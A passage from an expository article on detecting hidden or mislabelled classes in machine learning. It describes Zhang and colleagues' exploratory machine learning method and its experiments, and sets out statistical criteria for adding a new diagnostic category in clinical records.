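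Raynal and colleagues also list three results that would count against VER: it produces many more false claims of insufficiency than the other methods, its probes are no better than generic requests for data, or its advantage disappears in a second field. They admit that VER may only relabel established statistical practice. Until someone runs the benchmark, VER is best used as a checklist. Its most useful items are the search for faults in the measurement and the requirement to name a test that could prove the favoured explanation wrong.

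### Buying a new measurement

If the labels are sound and no available model does well, the inputs themselves may lack the necessary information. The method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, exploratory machine learning, is designed for this situation. In the version they published in 2021, Zhang and colleagues advise trying more training data and other algorithms first, and suspecting a hidden class only if the model still performs badly. The method then works as follows:

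1. Train a classifier that can decline to answer. A wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs θ, which is between 0 and 0.5, so the classifier should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is above θ. With θ = 0.2, it answers only if it is at least 80% sure.
2. List some candidate measurements and set a budget. Buy each measurement for a random sample of the training cases, retrain the classifier with it and see which one lowers the total cost most.
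3. Retrain the classifier with the winning measurement. Cases that it still declines to classify become candidates for a new class, and a person examines them for a common structure.
4. Keep the original classifier's confident answers. For new cases that it declines, take the extra measurement and use the retrained classifier.

The hidden class can be found this way because its cases have inconsistent labels. If half the patients with lung cancer are recorded as having asthma and half as having pneumonia, any answer for them will not match the record half the time. If a measurement separates these patients from the rest, the classifier can decline to answer for them, at a penalty of θ, and answer confidently for the others.

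To save money, the method drops poor candidates early. One experiment had 600 training cases, eight candidate sensors and a budget of 1,440 readings. Dividing the budget equally would give each sensor 180 readings. The method instead takes 480 readings in each of three rounds and discards the worse half of the sensors after each round. The eight sensors get 60 readings each in the first round, the remaining four get 120 more each in the second, and the last two get another 240 each in the third. The selected sensor then has 420 readings for training.

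Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 images of handwritten digits, for which six sets of measurements were available. They grouped nine of the digits into three classes of three, then hid one class by giving its training images the labels of the other two at random. The classifier started with one set of measurements and could buy from the other five. A 10% budget was enough to buy all five for a tenth of the 600 training images. The table gives average accuracy over 50 runs, counting a declined image as an answer of "hidden class", for four of the six starting sets:

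| Starting measurements | Nothing bought | 10% budget | 30% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological features | 57.5% | 71.1% | 87.0% |
| Fourier coefficients | 68.7% | 75.9% | 89.4% |
| Karhunen–Loève coefficients | 86.9% | 85.9% | 88.2% |
| Profile correlations | 93.4% | 92.4% | 92.5% |

New measurements helped a great deal when the original ones were poor, but hardly at all when they were good. The method also chose better among candidates when the original measurements were poor. With the three weakest starting sets, it picked one of the two best of five candidates in 80% to 92% of runs. With profile correlations, it did so in 44% to 48% of runs, little better than the 40% expected by chance.

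In a second experiment, people wore nine motion sensors while walking, running or jogging. The researchers randomly relabelled jogging as walking or running and started the classifier with one sensor. With a 30% budget, the method picked one of the two best additional sensors from eight of the nine starting points. From the ninth, it picked a sensor that allowed 91.8% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the best one.

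These results probably overstate how well the method would work in a clinic. Zhang and colleagues chose the final value of θ by its accuracy on the test data, using the true labels of the hidden class, which a clinic wouldn't have. They did the same for the classifier that bought nothing, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than the individual figures. The random relabelling is a more serious limitation, because it guarantees that the original classifier will be unsure about the hidden class. The experiments therefore don't include confident mistakes, which the method would accept without checking.

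There is some evidence that missing information can cause confident mistakes. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) examines models that predict whether students will pass online courses, and attributes some of their confident errors to information the models lacked. It suggests showing teachers typical examples so they can work out what information is missing. A clinic could also use some of its measurements on confident cases. If 3% of those cases belong to a hidden class, measuring 144 of them at random (a tenth of the budget in the sensor experiment) gives a 99% chance of including at least one from that class.

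Later work has mostly turned to easier versions of the problem. *Active Data Discovery* (2022) describes a way to search a large pool of unlabelled images for classes that are absent from the labelled data, and reports accuracy on those classes about 10% to 15% higher than with the best alternative. *On the Learning with Augmented Class via Forests* (Xu, Chen and Gao, 2025), from the same laboratory as Zhang and colleagues, studies classes that first appear at test time. Neither method deals with a class that is already in the training data under the wrong name. There seems to be no published trial of exploratory machine learning on real patients, and any trial would depend on somebody including the right measurement, such as a CT scan, among the candidates, because the method can't choose one that isn't there.

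### When to add a category

If the other faults have been ruled out and a group of patients still seems to need its own label, there is no generally accepted rule for when to add one. *Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples* (2021) acknowledges that the idea of a class is often subjective, and defines an unknown class geometrically, as a cluster of cases that a given type of model can separate from the known classes. This definition is convenient for an algorithm, but it is too broad for clinical use because X-rays from one scanner can also form a separable cluster. The method also assumes that the data contain no wrong labels.

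A better standard for a category is that independent reviewers agree on who belongs in it, that it predicts an outcome or the response to treatment in new patients, and that someone would act on it.

Agreement can look higher than it is when the category is small. Suppose that two reviewers sort 200 "asthma" patients, and each puts 20 in the new category. They agree about 180 patients, or 90%, but if each had picked 20 at random they would still have agreed about 164, or 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

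κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers' observed agreement is 0.90 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.82, so Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The reviewers chose the same patient only ten times, so the definition needs more work. Nobody can apply the category consistently without high agreement, but high agreement wouldn't prove that the category is real, since both reviewers may have learned the same mistake.

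To test whether the category predicts anything, the hospital should settle the definition and then apply it to enough new patients. If an inhaler helps 80% of patients in both groups and the hospital compares 20 from each, it will see a difference of at least 20 percentage points by chance about one time in six. With 100 in each group, this would happen less than one time in a thousand. Response to treatment is usually more informative than outcome alone. Two groups may die at different rates and still need the same treatment, so the new label would help doctors advise patients but not choose their treatment. Cardiologists still face the question of whether the proposed reclassification of heart attacks would improve treatment.

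The hospital should also write down which decision the category would change. A health centre without a scanner could use "possible lung cancer" to refer patients elsewhere. If there is nowhere to refer them, the label won't change their care, though it may help the centre argue for a scanner.

Despite these benefits, a new category may have too few cases to learn from. If it covers 0.2% of 5,000 records, the hospital has ten examples for training and testing combined. Even with ten cases for testing alone, a classifier that detected eight of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. It may be better to pool cases with other hospitals first, or to record the patients under "other" with the doctor's own description.

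New categories also make past and present figures hard to compare. If the clinic moves the ten patients with tumours out of "asthma", the number of asthma patients drops by 10% and the share helped by an inhaler rises from 72% to 80%, although nobody has received better care. The clinic can avoid this by keeping "asthma" as recorded and adding the new label beneath it. If it has to replace the old list, it can code one year's records with both lists and publish the difference.

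A mistaken split does harm as well. It leaves less training data for each label, and it may lead doctors to treat similar patients differently for no reason. It can be hard to reverse once billing software and guidelines depend on it. How much evidence a split needs should therefore depend on how easily people can undo it and on what happens if they wait. After a handful of missed cancers, a clinic could reasonably start referring patients with a cough and weight loss for scans, and stop if the scans find nothing. A committee revising a national code list should wait until several hospitals have found the same group and shown that its patients need different care.
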